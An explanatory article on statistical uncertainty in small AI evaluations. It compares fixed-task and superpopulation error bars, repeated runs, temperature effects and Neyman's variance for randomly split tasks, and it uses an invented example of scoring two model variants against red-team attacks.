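# Design-based and superpopulation uncertainty in small AI evaluations

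## What could have come out differently, and what is held fixed?

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks (questions, coding problems, simulated attacks), scores each attempt and reports an average. Careful evaluators add a margin of uncertainty, usually a standard error or a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians have two established ways to interpret that margin. Superpopulation inference treats the tasks as a sample from a larger, usually hypothetical, population of similar tasks, and the margin describes how far the sample average may be from the population average. Design-based inference treats the tasks as fixed and bases its probabilities on a random procedure that the evaluator carried out, such as randomly assigning tasks to models.

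In an invented example, a developer has two variants of a model, A and B, with different safeguards, and 20 red-team tasks. Each task is a scripted attack that tries to make the model do something it should refuse, and it scores 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attack succeeds on A in 12 tasks and on B in 6, so the success rates are 60% and 30%, a difference of 30 percentage points. For simplicity, each variant always responds to a given task the same way.

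An estimate's target, or estimand, is the quantity it estimates. The 30-point difference could estimate either of two targets. The fixed-task target is the average difference between A and B on these 20 attacks. The superpopulation target is the average difference over all the attacks that these 20 represent. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction for a single model, between "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in a benchmark and "generalized accuracy" across the broader universe of similar questions.

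### What a standard error imagines repeated

A standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if somebody repeated the study many times. For an average of *n* independent scores the textbook formula is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores across tasks. Variant A's scores, twelve 1s and eight 0s, have a standard deviation of about 0.50, which gives a standard error of 0.50/√20, or 11 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 38% to 82%. The 95% describes the procedure: over many repetitions, intervals built this way should capture the target about 95 times in 100, though with 20 tasks the approximation behind the 1.96 is rough. Statisticians call the actual rate of capture the interval's coverage. Some AI developers plot one standard error to either side instead. *Why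 AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* warns that this shrinks the visible uncertainty by about half and can make two models look clearly different when they are not.

The arithmetic does not determine what is repeated. Under the usual reading of *s*/√*n*, the evaluator draws a fresh set of 20 tasks each time. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Kline and Masten, 2025) instead requires a design-based interval to capture the average effect at the stated rate "across repeated re-assignments of treatment". Under that definition, the 20 attacks stay fixed and only the lottery is repeated.

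### Potential outcomes and two ways to run the evaluation

To work out what another lottery would have produced, we need scores that the evaluator may not have observed. The standard approach uses potential outcomes, which are the scores a task would receive under each variant, whether or not the evaluator sees them. Each task in the example has two potential outcomes, and the 20 tasks fall into four types.

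| Type of task | Number of tasks | Score under A | Score under B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on both | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack succeeds only on A | 8 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Attack succeeds only on B | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Attack succeeds on neither | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 20 | 60% | 30% | +30 points |

In a crossed design, every variant attempts every task, so the evaluator sees both scores for each task. In a split design, the evaluator randomly assigns each task to only one variant, say ten tasks to A and ten to B, and sees one score per task. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents the full list of potential outcomes as a "Science Table", and a split design reveals only half of that table.

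Medical studies usually have to split patients between treatments. Ding gives the example of a patient with a headache who took nothing yesterday and aspirin today. This does not reveal both potential outcomes, because the patient yesterday and the patient today are two different experimental units. A language model can start the same task again with no memory of the first attempt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same comparison, noting that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts. So the crossed design is often available for tests on models alone, and a split is hard to avoid mainly when the test involves a person who cannot approach the same task fresh a second time.

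A drawback of the split design is that the estimate depends on which tasks the lottery assigns to each variant. Suppose A gets three of the tasks where both attacks succeed, five of the "only A" tasks, none of the "only B" tasks and two of the "neither" tasks. The attack then succeeds on A in 8 of 10 tasks and on B in 3 of 10, so the estimated difference is 50 percentage points. If the two groups of ten are swapped, the attack succeeds on A in 4 of 10 and on B in 3 of 10, a difference of 10 points. The tasks, the variants and every entry in the table are the same in both cases. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 tasks into two groups of ten, and design-based inference is about how the estimate varies across them.

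Writing down just two potential outcomes per task assumes that a task's score doesn't depend on which variants the other tasks were assigned to, and that each variant has only one version. A model that carried memory from one attack to the next would violate the first assumption, and a developer who quietly patched variant B halfway through the evaluation would violate the second. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, object that researchers often take these assumptions for granted, although they are strong claims about how the data arise.

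### Three sources of chance

A reported difference between two models can depend partly on which tasks were sampled, which variants were randomly selected, and what each model happened to output on that run.

Even if a model always gives the same answer to a given question, its score depends on which questions are drawn. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, where both models always give the same answers. If A has an even chance of getting a randomly drawn question right, its total has a standard deviation of 5 from one set of 100 to the next, so a gap of 2 is unremarkable. You couldn't see this variation by rerunning the same 100 questions, because the scores would be 50 and 52 every time.

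Random assignment between variants matters only in a split design. It accounts for the entire difference between the 10-point and 50-point estimates above, and it is the only source of uncertainty whose probabilities the evaluator knows exactly, because the evaluator set them.

Real evaluations also vary by chance from run to run, which the 20-task example does not include. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation by running coding agents in twelve configurations, ten times each, on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between an agent's best and worst run. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, did not help. One agent at that setting solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst run and 25.2% on its best. Bjarnason and colleagues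 point to rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and to the way inference software batches requests. They also found that two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text.

Two sets of questions can produce the same average score but differ in how much of the uncertainty comes from which questions were drawn and how much comes from chance in each run. NIST gives an example from two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, on which a group of models scored roughly 83% on average. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but differed more from question to question. On problems about the validity of logical statements, they were less consistent on any one question but differed less from question to question. The first pattern creates more uncertainty for an evaluator who wants to know how the models would do on new questions,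 and the second for one who reruns the same questions.

Whether question sampling or run-to-run variation contributes more uncertainty also depends on the estimand. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, the limited number of questions gives a score a standard error of 0.15, and run-to-run variation raises the total only to 0.17. For the difference between two models on the same questions, however, Wang usually found that run-to-run variation contributed more.

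The two frameworks count these sources differently.

| Source of chance | Design-based inference | Superpopulation inference |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the evaluator drew | No: the tasks are fixed | Yes |
| Which variant each task went to | Yes, in a split design | Yes, in a split design |
| What the model produced on that run | Only if the evaluator adds it | Yes, through the spread of the scores |

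The last row needs explanation. Classical design-based inference treats potential outcomes as fixed numbers, so a lucky run becomes part of the task's score. An evaluator who wants the average over all possible runs has to account for run-to-run variation separately, ideally by repeating runs. Under superpopulation inference, the standard deviation *s* already reflects both luck and task difficulty, even with a single run per task. Superpopulation inference also accounts for the lottery. In the version that *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) sets out for experiments, the draw of the units and their assignment are both random.

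### Missing tasks and missing outcomes

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, distinguish two kinds of missing data. Under sampling, the missing data are the units left out of the sample, and a different sample would have revealed different units. Under treatment assignment, even if the researcher observes every unit, the outcomes those units would have had under the other treatment are missing. Michler and Josephson (2021), in *Recent Developments in Inference*, use a grocery store as an example. A survey of some shoppers leaves the others unobserved. Scanner data cover all of them but do not show what a shopper who bought an item would have done in the alternative state.

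Sampling and assignment can both leave outcomes unobserved in the same evaluation. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 attacks at random from a bank of 200, then splits them at random between A and B. The bank has 400 potential outcomes, one under A and one under B for each attack. The evaluator doesn't see 360 of these because their attacks weren't sampled, or another 20 because each sampled attack was assigned to only one of A and B. That leaves 20 observed outcomes.

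No uncertainty remains once both gaps are closed. Abadie and colleagues consider a dataset that covers all 50 US states and ask how an average outcome differs between two groups of states. They argue that the answer is known with certainty, so its standard error should be zero, and that a researcher who reports a positive one is implicitly making a claim about some larger population. The same reasoning applies to a crossed evaluation of the 20 attacks with deterministic outcomes, where the fixed-task difference is exactly 30 points. An error bar is meaningful only for a claim about other attacks or about a model whose responses vary.

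In a split evaluation, by contrast, half of the table stays hidden even though every task took part. Kline and Masten give the example of a population of six units, three of them treated, whose outcomes must lie between 0 and 1. The observed outcomes alone allow an average effect anywhere from −1/6 to 5/6. The same reasoning applies to the 20 attacks. In an evenly balanced lottery, the attack might succeed on A in 6 of its 10 tasks and on B in 3 of its 10. If the ten unseen scores for A were all 0 and the ten for B all 1, the true difference (A minus B) would be −35 points; if they were reversed, it would be +65. Random assignment rules out neither extreme, since a lottery can always turn out lopsided, but it makes large imbalances between the two groups improbable. Design-based intervals rely on the evaluator being able to calculate how improbable they are.

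The two kinds of randomness support different conclusions. Abadie and colleagues tie random assignment to internal validity, meaning a sound estimate of the effect among the units studied, and random sampling to external validity, meaning that the estimate can be extended from those units to the population. Estimating the average effect in the population requires both. If a developer picks 20 attacks by hand and uses random assignment among them, the results support a conclusion about those 20 but don't show whether they resemble the attacks the developer left out.

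### Where the two frameworks come from

Design-based inference for experiments goes back to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the notation of potential outcomes in 1923. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, he also worked out how the difference between two group averages behaves when only the assignment is random. Ronald Fisher argued in *Design of Experiments* (1935) that randomisation gives statistical inference a "reasoned basis", and used it to test the hypothesis that a treatment makes no difference to any unit. Aronow and colleagues trace the extension to survey sampling to a 1934 paper by Neyman. In survey sampling, the population is a finite list, such as the households of a district, and the randomness lies in which of them the survey selects. The survey literature also gave the terms "design-based" and "superpopulation" their present sense.

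That history explains why design-based and superpopulation inference may be confused, since random sampling can itself be part of a design. If the developer drew 20 attacks at random from a bank of 200, the probabilities of that draw are known, and inference about the bank is design-based in the survey statistician's sense. Superpopulation inference goes further and assumes a population that nobody has listed. Aronow and colleagues place random draws from an infinite superpopulation among the "largely allegorical notions" on which model-based inference relies. The wider population is not always allegorical, however. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) discusses an experiment on 96 lawyers and notes that the wider target would be of interest if they were a random selection from, say, all lawyers in California. The same estimator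 is used there for the 96 lawyers and for the wider population, but its variance differs.

Papers on AI evaluation take both the superpopulation and the finite-population view. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as draws from an unseen superpopulation. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, likewise treats the score on a fixed set of items as a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) argues that the finite-population view is the natural one for benchmarking and auditing, because evaluators often construct the evaluation set in advance and treat it as the population they care about.

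## What do the usual error bars claim when every model answers every task?

AI evaluators usually compute error bars with formulas that Miller collected in 2024 for claims about a superpopulation, the larger population of tasks from which the test set is treated as a sample. When every model answers every task, the results also support a narrower claim about just the tasks in the set. The estimate is the same for both claims, but its standard error can differ several-fold.

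### Miller's formulas

Miller splits the score on question *i* into two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's average score on that question over infinitely many runs, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference between a single run's score and that average. If a model solves a coding problem in 70% of its attempts, $x_i$ is 0.7, and $\varepsilon_i$ is 0.3 when an attempt succeeds and −0.7 when it fails. The target is the average of $x$ over the whole superpopulation, and the standard error is the textbook *s*/√*n*. When every score is 0 or 1, this is roughly $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the share of successes. Miller notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used this formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

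Common evaluation software computes the same quantity. Inspect is a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect's built-in `stderr()` function returns the standard error of the mean, and most documented scorers report it next to accuracy by default. An evaluator who accepts the default gets a superpopulation standard error without having to name a population.

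The luck in each run averages to zero, so the variance of the overall score is a sum of two terms:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + E[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Var(*x*) is the between-task part, which reflects how much the model's expected score varies from question to question. The run-to-run part, $E[\sigma_i^2]$, is the variance in score between runs of the same question, averaged over questions. Running each question *K* times and averaging the results divides the run-to-run part by *K*. If a model answers a multiple-choice question in a single token, the evaluator can remove the run-to-run part by using the probability that the model gives to the correct answer as the score. Neither method reduces Var(*x*), which is a property of the superpopulation, and only adding questions reduces its contribution.

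To compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference $d_i$ between their scores on each question and treating those differences as the data:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

This paired standard error is smaller than the one for two unrelated samples whenever the models tend to do badly on the same questions. Pairing reduces the variance by $2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)/n$. In Miller's illustration, two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no run-to-run randomness, and pairing cuts the variance by a third. However, pairing doesn't change the quantity being estimated. The *n* in the denominator still counts draws from a superpopulation, as it does in the clustered version that Miller recommends for questions that come in related groups.

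The superpopulation target also determines how many questions an evaluator needs. Miller calculates that detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points between the same two models 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. The calculation assumes no randomness in how the models answer a given question, so all of those questions are needed to average out the choice of questions.

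### The same scores with the tasks held fixed

Now suppose the evaluator only wants to know how the model performs on the *N* tasks in the set. The model attempts each task *R* times, and $p_i$ is its probability of success on task *i* (Miller's $x_i$ when scores are 0 or 1). The target is the plain average of the $p_i$.

The error follows in three steps. A single run on task *i* scores 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. The average of *R* independent runs has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/R$. The overall score is the average of *N* such task averages, so its variance is their sum divided by $N^2$:

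$$\text{Var}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{R} = \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{NR}$$

The bar denotes an average over the tasks. $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, for a task that the model solves half the time, and it is 0 for a task that the model always or never solves. So the error comes only from tasks that the model solves on some attempts but not others, and trivial or impossible tasks add none, whatever their proportions in the benchmark.

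For the superpopulation target, the same design gives

$$\text{Var}_{\text{super}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{R}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of *p* across the population of tasks. As *R* grows, the fixed-task variance shrinks to zero, because the evaluator learns each $p_i$ exactly and nothing else is unknown. The superpopulation variance stops falling at $\sigma_b^2/N$. After a million runs the evaluator would know everything about these *N* tasks and still have only *N* of them.

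Another of Miller's illustrations shows the size of the floor. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the between-task part of the variance is 1/12 and the run-to-run part is 1/6. With 20 tasks, the standard errors of a single model's score are as follows.

| Runs per task | Fixed-task standard error | Superpopulation standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 11.2 points |
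| 2 | 6.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points | 6.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.5 points |

Increasing the number of runs per task from one to ten cuts the fixed-task error by about two thirds, but the superpopulation error by little more than a third. Another 90 runs per task barely change the superpopulation error.

Planning also depends on whether the target is the 198 questions themselves or a wider population of tasks. Miller compares two models on 198 questions, accounting for random variation between runs. For the wider population, raising the number of runs per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest difference the evaluation can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. If the 198 questions are the target, the between-task term drops out of Miller's formula, and the same increase in runs lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11.5 points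 to 3.6.

The fixed-task formula needs at least two runs per task, because a single success doesn't show whether the model always solves the task or got lucky. With *R* runs per task, the evaluator substitutes the observed success rate for $p_i$ and multiplies by *R*/(*R*−1), because the variance estimate would otherwise be too low when there are few runs. *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026) applies this estimate to 600 test items with ten calls each, and states that its intervals describe uncertainty from repeated calls, not performance on new monitoring sites.

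An evaluator with only one run per task can use the textbook standard error as a cautious bound. On average, its square equals the fixed-task variance plus a term for the spread of the $p_i$, so it tends to be too large. Ye (2026) proves in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that several more elaborate intervals built for randomly drawn problems also cover the fixed-benchmark target, but are wider than necessary. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score is 50% on every repetition, so there is no sampling noise, yet the textbook formula gives the largest standard error that 0-or-1 scores can produce.

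Papers sometimes switch between the two targets. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) models each prompt's difficulty as a random draw from an unknown distribution, which is the superpopulation view. It then studies only how the number of generations per prompt affects the variance, on the grounds that the benchmark data are typically fixed.

### Twenty attacks, two variants

The 20 red-team attacks have deterministic outcomes, so every success probability is 0 or 1 and every $p(1-p)$ is 0. The formula therefore gives a standard error of zero for the 30-point fixed-task difference.

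The superpopulation standard error comes from the 20 differences. Eight are +1, two are −1 and ten are 0. Their mean is 0.30. Their squares sum to 10, so their variance is

$$\frac{10 - 20 \times 0.30^2}{19} = \frac{8.2}{19} \approx 0.432$$

Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.147, or 14.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from about 1 to 59 points. If the 20 attacks represent a wider class, variant B's advantage across that class could be tiny or about twice the observed one. The interval barely excludes zero, which is weak evidence of an advantage with so few tasks.

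Pairing hardly reduces the standard error here, because the two variants' scores have a correlation of only 0.09. The unpaired standard error would be 15.4 points. An attack's success on A is a poor predictor of its success on B, possibly because the two sets of safeguards block different kinds of attack.

The target can also lie between an infinite superpopulation and the 20 attacks alone. Suppose the developer drew the 20 at random from a bank of 200 and wants to estimate the result for the whole bank. The standard survey-sampling correction multiplies the variance by the fraction of the bank not drawn, 180/200, which lowers the standard error to 13.9 points. If the bank contains only those 20 attacks, the standard error is zero. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses this finite-population view to save money. Its method puts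 only some of a benchmark's questions to a model and gives an interval for the model's accuracy on the full list. It matches the interval width of uniform random sampling with up to five times fewer queries.

In experiments on people, the two targets are called the sample average treatment effect, which is the average effect on the units in the study, and the population average treatment effect, which is the average effect in the population those units come from. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) calls both sensible targets, and warns that an interval for one may not have the right coverage for the other.

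### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much the choice of target matters on a real benchmark. They gave the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise site, to 16 models from five providers. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, one detailed and one minimal, and LeetCode's own judge marked the programs. The researchers dropped one problem because one model returned no response to it under one of the prompts, which left 99 problems and 15,840 judged runs in a fully crossed design.

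With 99 problems and five runs, each model has 495 results per prompt. Zhou and colleagues show that an interval that treats these results as independent trials is wrong for both targets. For the median model, it is about 2.05 times too narrow for new problems, because five attempts at one problem are far from equivalent to attempts at five separate problems. It is also about 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems themselves, since it includes stable differences in difficulty as chance variation.

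GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6% with the detailed prompt, is typical. Its pooled interval is 8.6 points wide. The interval is 4.1 points wide for the fixed benchmark, using the formula above, and 18.2 for new problems. Zhou and colleagues computed the interval for new problems with a bootstrap, which imitates fresh sampling by redrawing from the existing data. They redrew 99 problems with replacement, redrew five runs within each, and repeated this 2,000 times. For the weaker model Qwen-Turbo, which almost always gave the same result on a problem, the interval is 1.9 points wide for the fixed benchmark and 18.6 for new problems.

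They also simulated 1,000 datasets with the same amount of variation as a real model's results and checked how often each kind of interval contained each target. These are the figures for the simulation based on Qwen-Plus.

| Nominal 95% interval | Average width | Captures the population average | Captures the average on the 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 495 runs | 8.4 points | 66.6% | 100% |
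| Redrawing problems and runs | 17.3 points | 95.6% | 100% |
| Fixed benchmark | 4.1 points | 34.7% | 93.6% |

Someone who reads the fixed-benchmark interval as a claim about coding problems in general would be wrong about two times in three. Using the wide interval for the fixed-benchmark average is safer, because it always contains that average, but it is about four times as wide as it needs to be.

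The choice of target also affects rankings. Zhou and colleagues compared each model with its neighbour on the leaderboard, redrawing the same problems for both. For performance on new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs were statistically unresolved at the 95% level, including every pair among the top three. One of the 12 is Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 53.3% and 48.7%. But their listed run-to-run variances give a fixed-benchmark standard error of only 1.5 points for the difference. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 7.5 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better on these 99 problems. The same calculation separates at least eight of the 15 adjacent pairs.

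More runs would do little to separate the pairs of models that remain unresolved on new problems. Compared with a single run, even unlimited repetition would narrow the superpopulation interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the most variable results. Repetition helps so little because, on average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that when problems cost nothing to add, an evaluator who wants to generalise should run each problem once and spend the rest of the budget on more problems. Repetition becomes worthwhile once a new verified problem costs more than about 3.5 model runs. The main reason to run each problem two or three times is to estimate how much of the variance is luck, which cannot be done from a single run.

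These figures come from one benchmark run at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the models' word choices fairly predictable. Repetition would matter more on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty, or at a higher temperature. Because the problems were simply the newest available, Zhou and colleagues call the superpopulation reading an idealisation and report the fixed-benchmark reading beside it.

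### NIST's two accuracies

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in a US government report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They tested 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. They estimated both benchmark accuracy (the fixed-task target) and generalized accuracy (the superpopulation target).

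In NIST's overview, the simple method, the textbook *s*/√*n*, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but its intervals are much too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST adds that the same data may show a significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the LeetCode problems.

Keller and colleagues tried a third method, a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each question, treating the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than either the simple method or averages over repeated trials. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of that distribution, although the fitted model offers some ways to check them.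 The narrower intervals still describe accuracy on the superpopulation, not on the fixed benchmark.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang calls the run-to-run part of Miller's variance prediction noise, the between-task part data noise, and the two combined total noise.

With one run per question, the fixed-task standard error is the prediction noise alone, and the superpopulation standard error is the total noise. With unlimited runs per question, the superpopulation standard error would fall to the data noise.

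Zhou and colleagues found that run-to-run variation accounted for little of the variance in a model's score, a median of 6.4% with five runs per problem. Wang usually found the opposite when comparing two models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the data noise in a comparison was typically less than half the prediction noise, which comes from run-to-run variation. The two results are compatible because pairing cancels only the variation the models share. Question difficulty drops out of the difference when the same questions are hard for both models, while their run-to-run variation is independent and adds up. Temperature also matters, since Wang found that prediction noise dominated mainly at settings of 0.7 to 1, well above the 0.3 that Zhou and colleagues used.

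So when two similar models are compared, repeated runs can help a lot, even if the evaluator wants to generalise. Wang calculates this for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, with a model that gets half of them right. An unpaired comparison with one run has a standard error of about 6 points. Pairing or averaging over many runs reduces it to 4 points, and doing both reduces it to 1 to 2. The effect is stronger for two models trained from the same starting checkpoint. In such a comparison on a set of software-repair tasks, the data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total noise to roughly a quarter.

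The red-team example is at the opposite extreme. Its variants have no prediction noise and their scores are nearly uncorrelated, so data noise makes up the entire 14.7 points and further runs would not reduce it. Wang's measurements all come from tests of whether an answer is correct, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of evaluation. It may not hold when a developer compares two sets of safeguards.

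Wang is also firmer than Ye about which noise belongs in a comparison. Wang lets an evaluator ignore data noise when the specific questions are what matters, as in a driving theory test with a published question list or an attempt on a famous open problem. Most evaluations aim to measure an underlying ability, and Wang says these must not ignore data noise. Wang therefore marks the error bars of Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, as incorrect because they measure only prediction noise. Ye considers the fixed benchmark the proper target when comparing two models on the same problems, since a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. By Ye's standard, such error bars could be correct for a claim about the tasks in Terminal-Bench, but they would still be too narrow for a claim about how well agents handle such work in general.

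### Why temperature zero does not help

An evaluator might set the temperature to 0 to remove run-to-run variation, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. In theory, this makes every $p_i$ either 0 or 1 and brings the fixed-task error to zero after a single run. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks remains. In the red-team example, where the models already behave this way, the superpopulation standard error is 14.7 points.

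Lowering the temperature can increase the between-task variance. Miller considers a true-or-false test that a model answers in one token, with its chance of being right spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the between-task variance is 1/12 and the luck of a single run adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model gets a question right if its chance was above one half and wrong otherwise. This removes the luck but raises the between-task variance to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. With 20 such questions, the standard error is 11.2 points at either temperature. Repeating the runs would reduce it toward 6.5 points at temperature 1 but would not change it at temperature 0.

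Wang observed this shift in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

A lower temperature can also change what the evaluation measures. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly in Miller's example are spread between 1/3 and 1, its average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. An interval around the 75%, however narrow, does not show how the model performs at the temperature its users will have.

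Temperature 0 also leaves some run-to-run variation. Bjarnason and colleagues showed this with coding agents, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points it out for hosted models. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the lab got 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at that setting. All 1,000 were identical once the lab replaced the low-level software with versions whose results do not depend on how the server batches requests. The effect on scores can be small. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models at temperature 0 on 6,596 phrasings of school mathematics problems, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally in both directions. Miller advises leaving the temperature at the setting under study and averaging over runs to reduce the random variation.

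## What does Neyman's variance say when tasks are randomly split between models?

When both variants are tested on all 20 red-team attacks, the fixed-task difference is exactly 30 points and has no standard error. If the developer instead randomly assigns ten attacks to variant A and the other ten to variant B, the estimated difference depends on which attacks each variant receives. Neyman's 1923 formula for this estimate's variance has three terms, and a split evaluation can estimate only two of them.

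### Why evaluators split tasks

When a task is scored under only one condition, the reason is usually that a human participant can't attempt the same task afresh. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a design that partly addresses this. Each participant did two different programming tasks, one with AI and one without, and a lottery decided the order of the conditions and which task went with which condition. Nobody attempted the same task under both conditions, so each combination of person and task still has one missing score. Other studies assign each person to a single condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reserves the term "AI evaluation RCT" for studies that randomise human participants to estimate a causal effect.

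An attempt can also change the environment. If one agent repairs a fault in a live system, a second agent has nothing to repair unless the evaluator can restore the earlier state. Another reason to split 20 tasks between two models is that it takes 20 runs, instead of the 40 needed to run both models on every task.

Chatbot companies have another reason to split tasks randomly, which is that users find it difficult to compare two answers when the answers are long or the conversation has many turns. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) note this problem in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. They propose that two models both answer the user's prompt, and that the system forwards one response at random and the user rates only that one. The evaluator keeps the other response and can analyse features such as its tone, but never learns what rating it would have received.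 If the only question is which model wrote the better responses, the analysis compares average ratings between two randomly formed groups.

Most live A/B tests randomise users instead of prompts, which can change what the test measures. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. The new model also writes excellent drafts more often, which encourages its users to bring a difficult request next. Over two rounds, the new model's success rate is about 81% and the old model's about 87%, although the new one is at least as good on both kinds of request. Adding users would not remove this reversal, because the two models receive different tasks. The formulas below assume that the evaluator fixes the list of tasks before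 randomly assigning them to models.

### Deriving the variance

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores that task *i* would receive under A and under B. The lottery sends $n_A$ of the *n* tasks to A and the remaining $n_B$ to B, and $Z_i$ is 1 if task *i* goes to A and 0 if it goes to B. The estimate is the difference between the two observed averages:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i Z_i a_i - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_i (1-Z_i)\, b_i$$

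Only the assignments $Z_i$ are random. Each task has the same chance, $n_A/n$, of going to A, so $\hat\tau$ is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible splits is the true difference on the *n* tasks.

For the variance, the proof in *A First Course in Causal Inference* collects everything that multiplies $Z_i$:

$$\hat\tau = \sum_i Z_i\left(\frac{a_i}{n_A}+\frac{b_i}{n_B}\right) - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_i b_i$$

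The last sum is the same in every lottery, so it adds no variance. What remains is the total of the bracketed quantity over a random sample of $n_A$ tasks from the list of *n*. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the variance of such a total, which is $n_A n_B/n$ times the variance of the quantity across the whole list. Expanding that variance gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{n_B}{n\,n_A}S_A^2 + \frac{n_A}{n\,n_B}S_B^2 + \frac{2}{n}S_{AB}$$

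Here $S_A^2$ and $S_B^2$ are the variances of the two columns of potential outcomes across all *n* tasks, with *n* − 1 in the denominator, and $S_{AB}$ is their covariance. The effect variation $S_\tau^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference $a_i - b_i$, so it equals $S_A^2 + S_B^2 - 2S_{AB}$. Using this to replace the covariance gives Neyman's formula:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{S_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{S_B^2}{n_B} - \frac{S_\tau^2}{n}$$

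In the red-team example, $S_A^2$ is 4.8/19 or 0.253, $S_B^2$ is 4.2/19 or 0.221, and $S_\tau^2$ is 8.2/19 or 0.432. With ten tasks per variant,

$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{0.253}{10} + \frac{0.221}{10} - \frac{0.432}{20} \approx 0.0474 - 0.0216 = 0.0258$$

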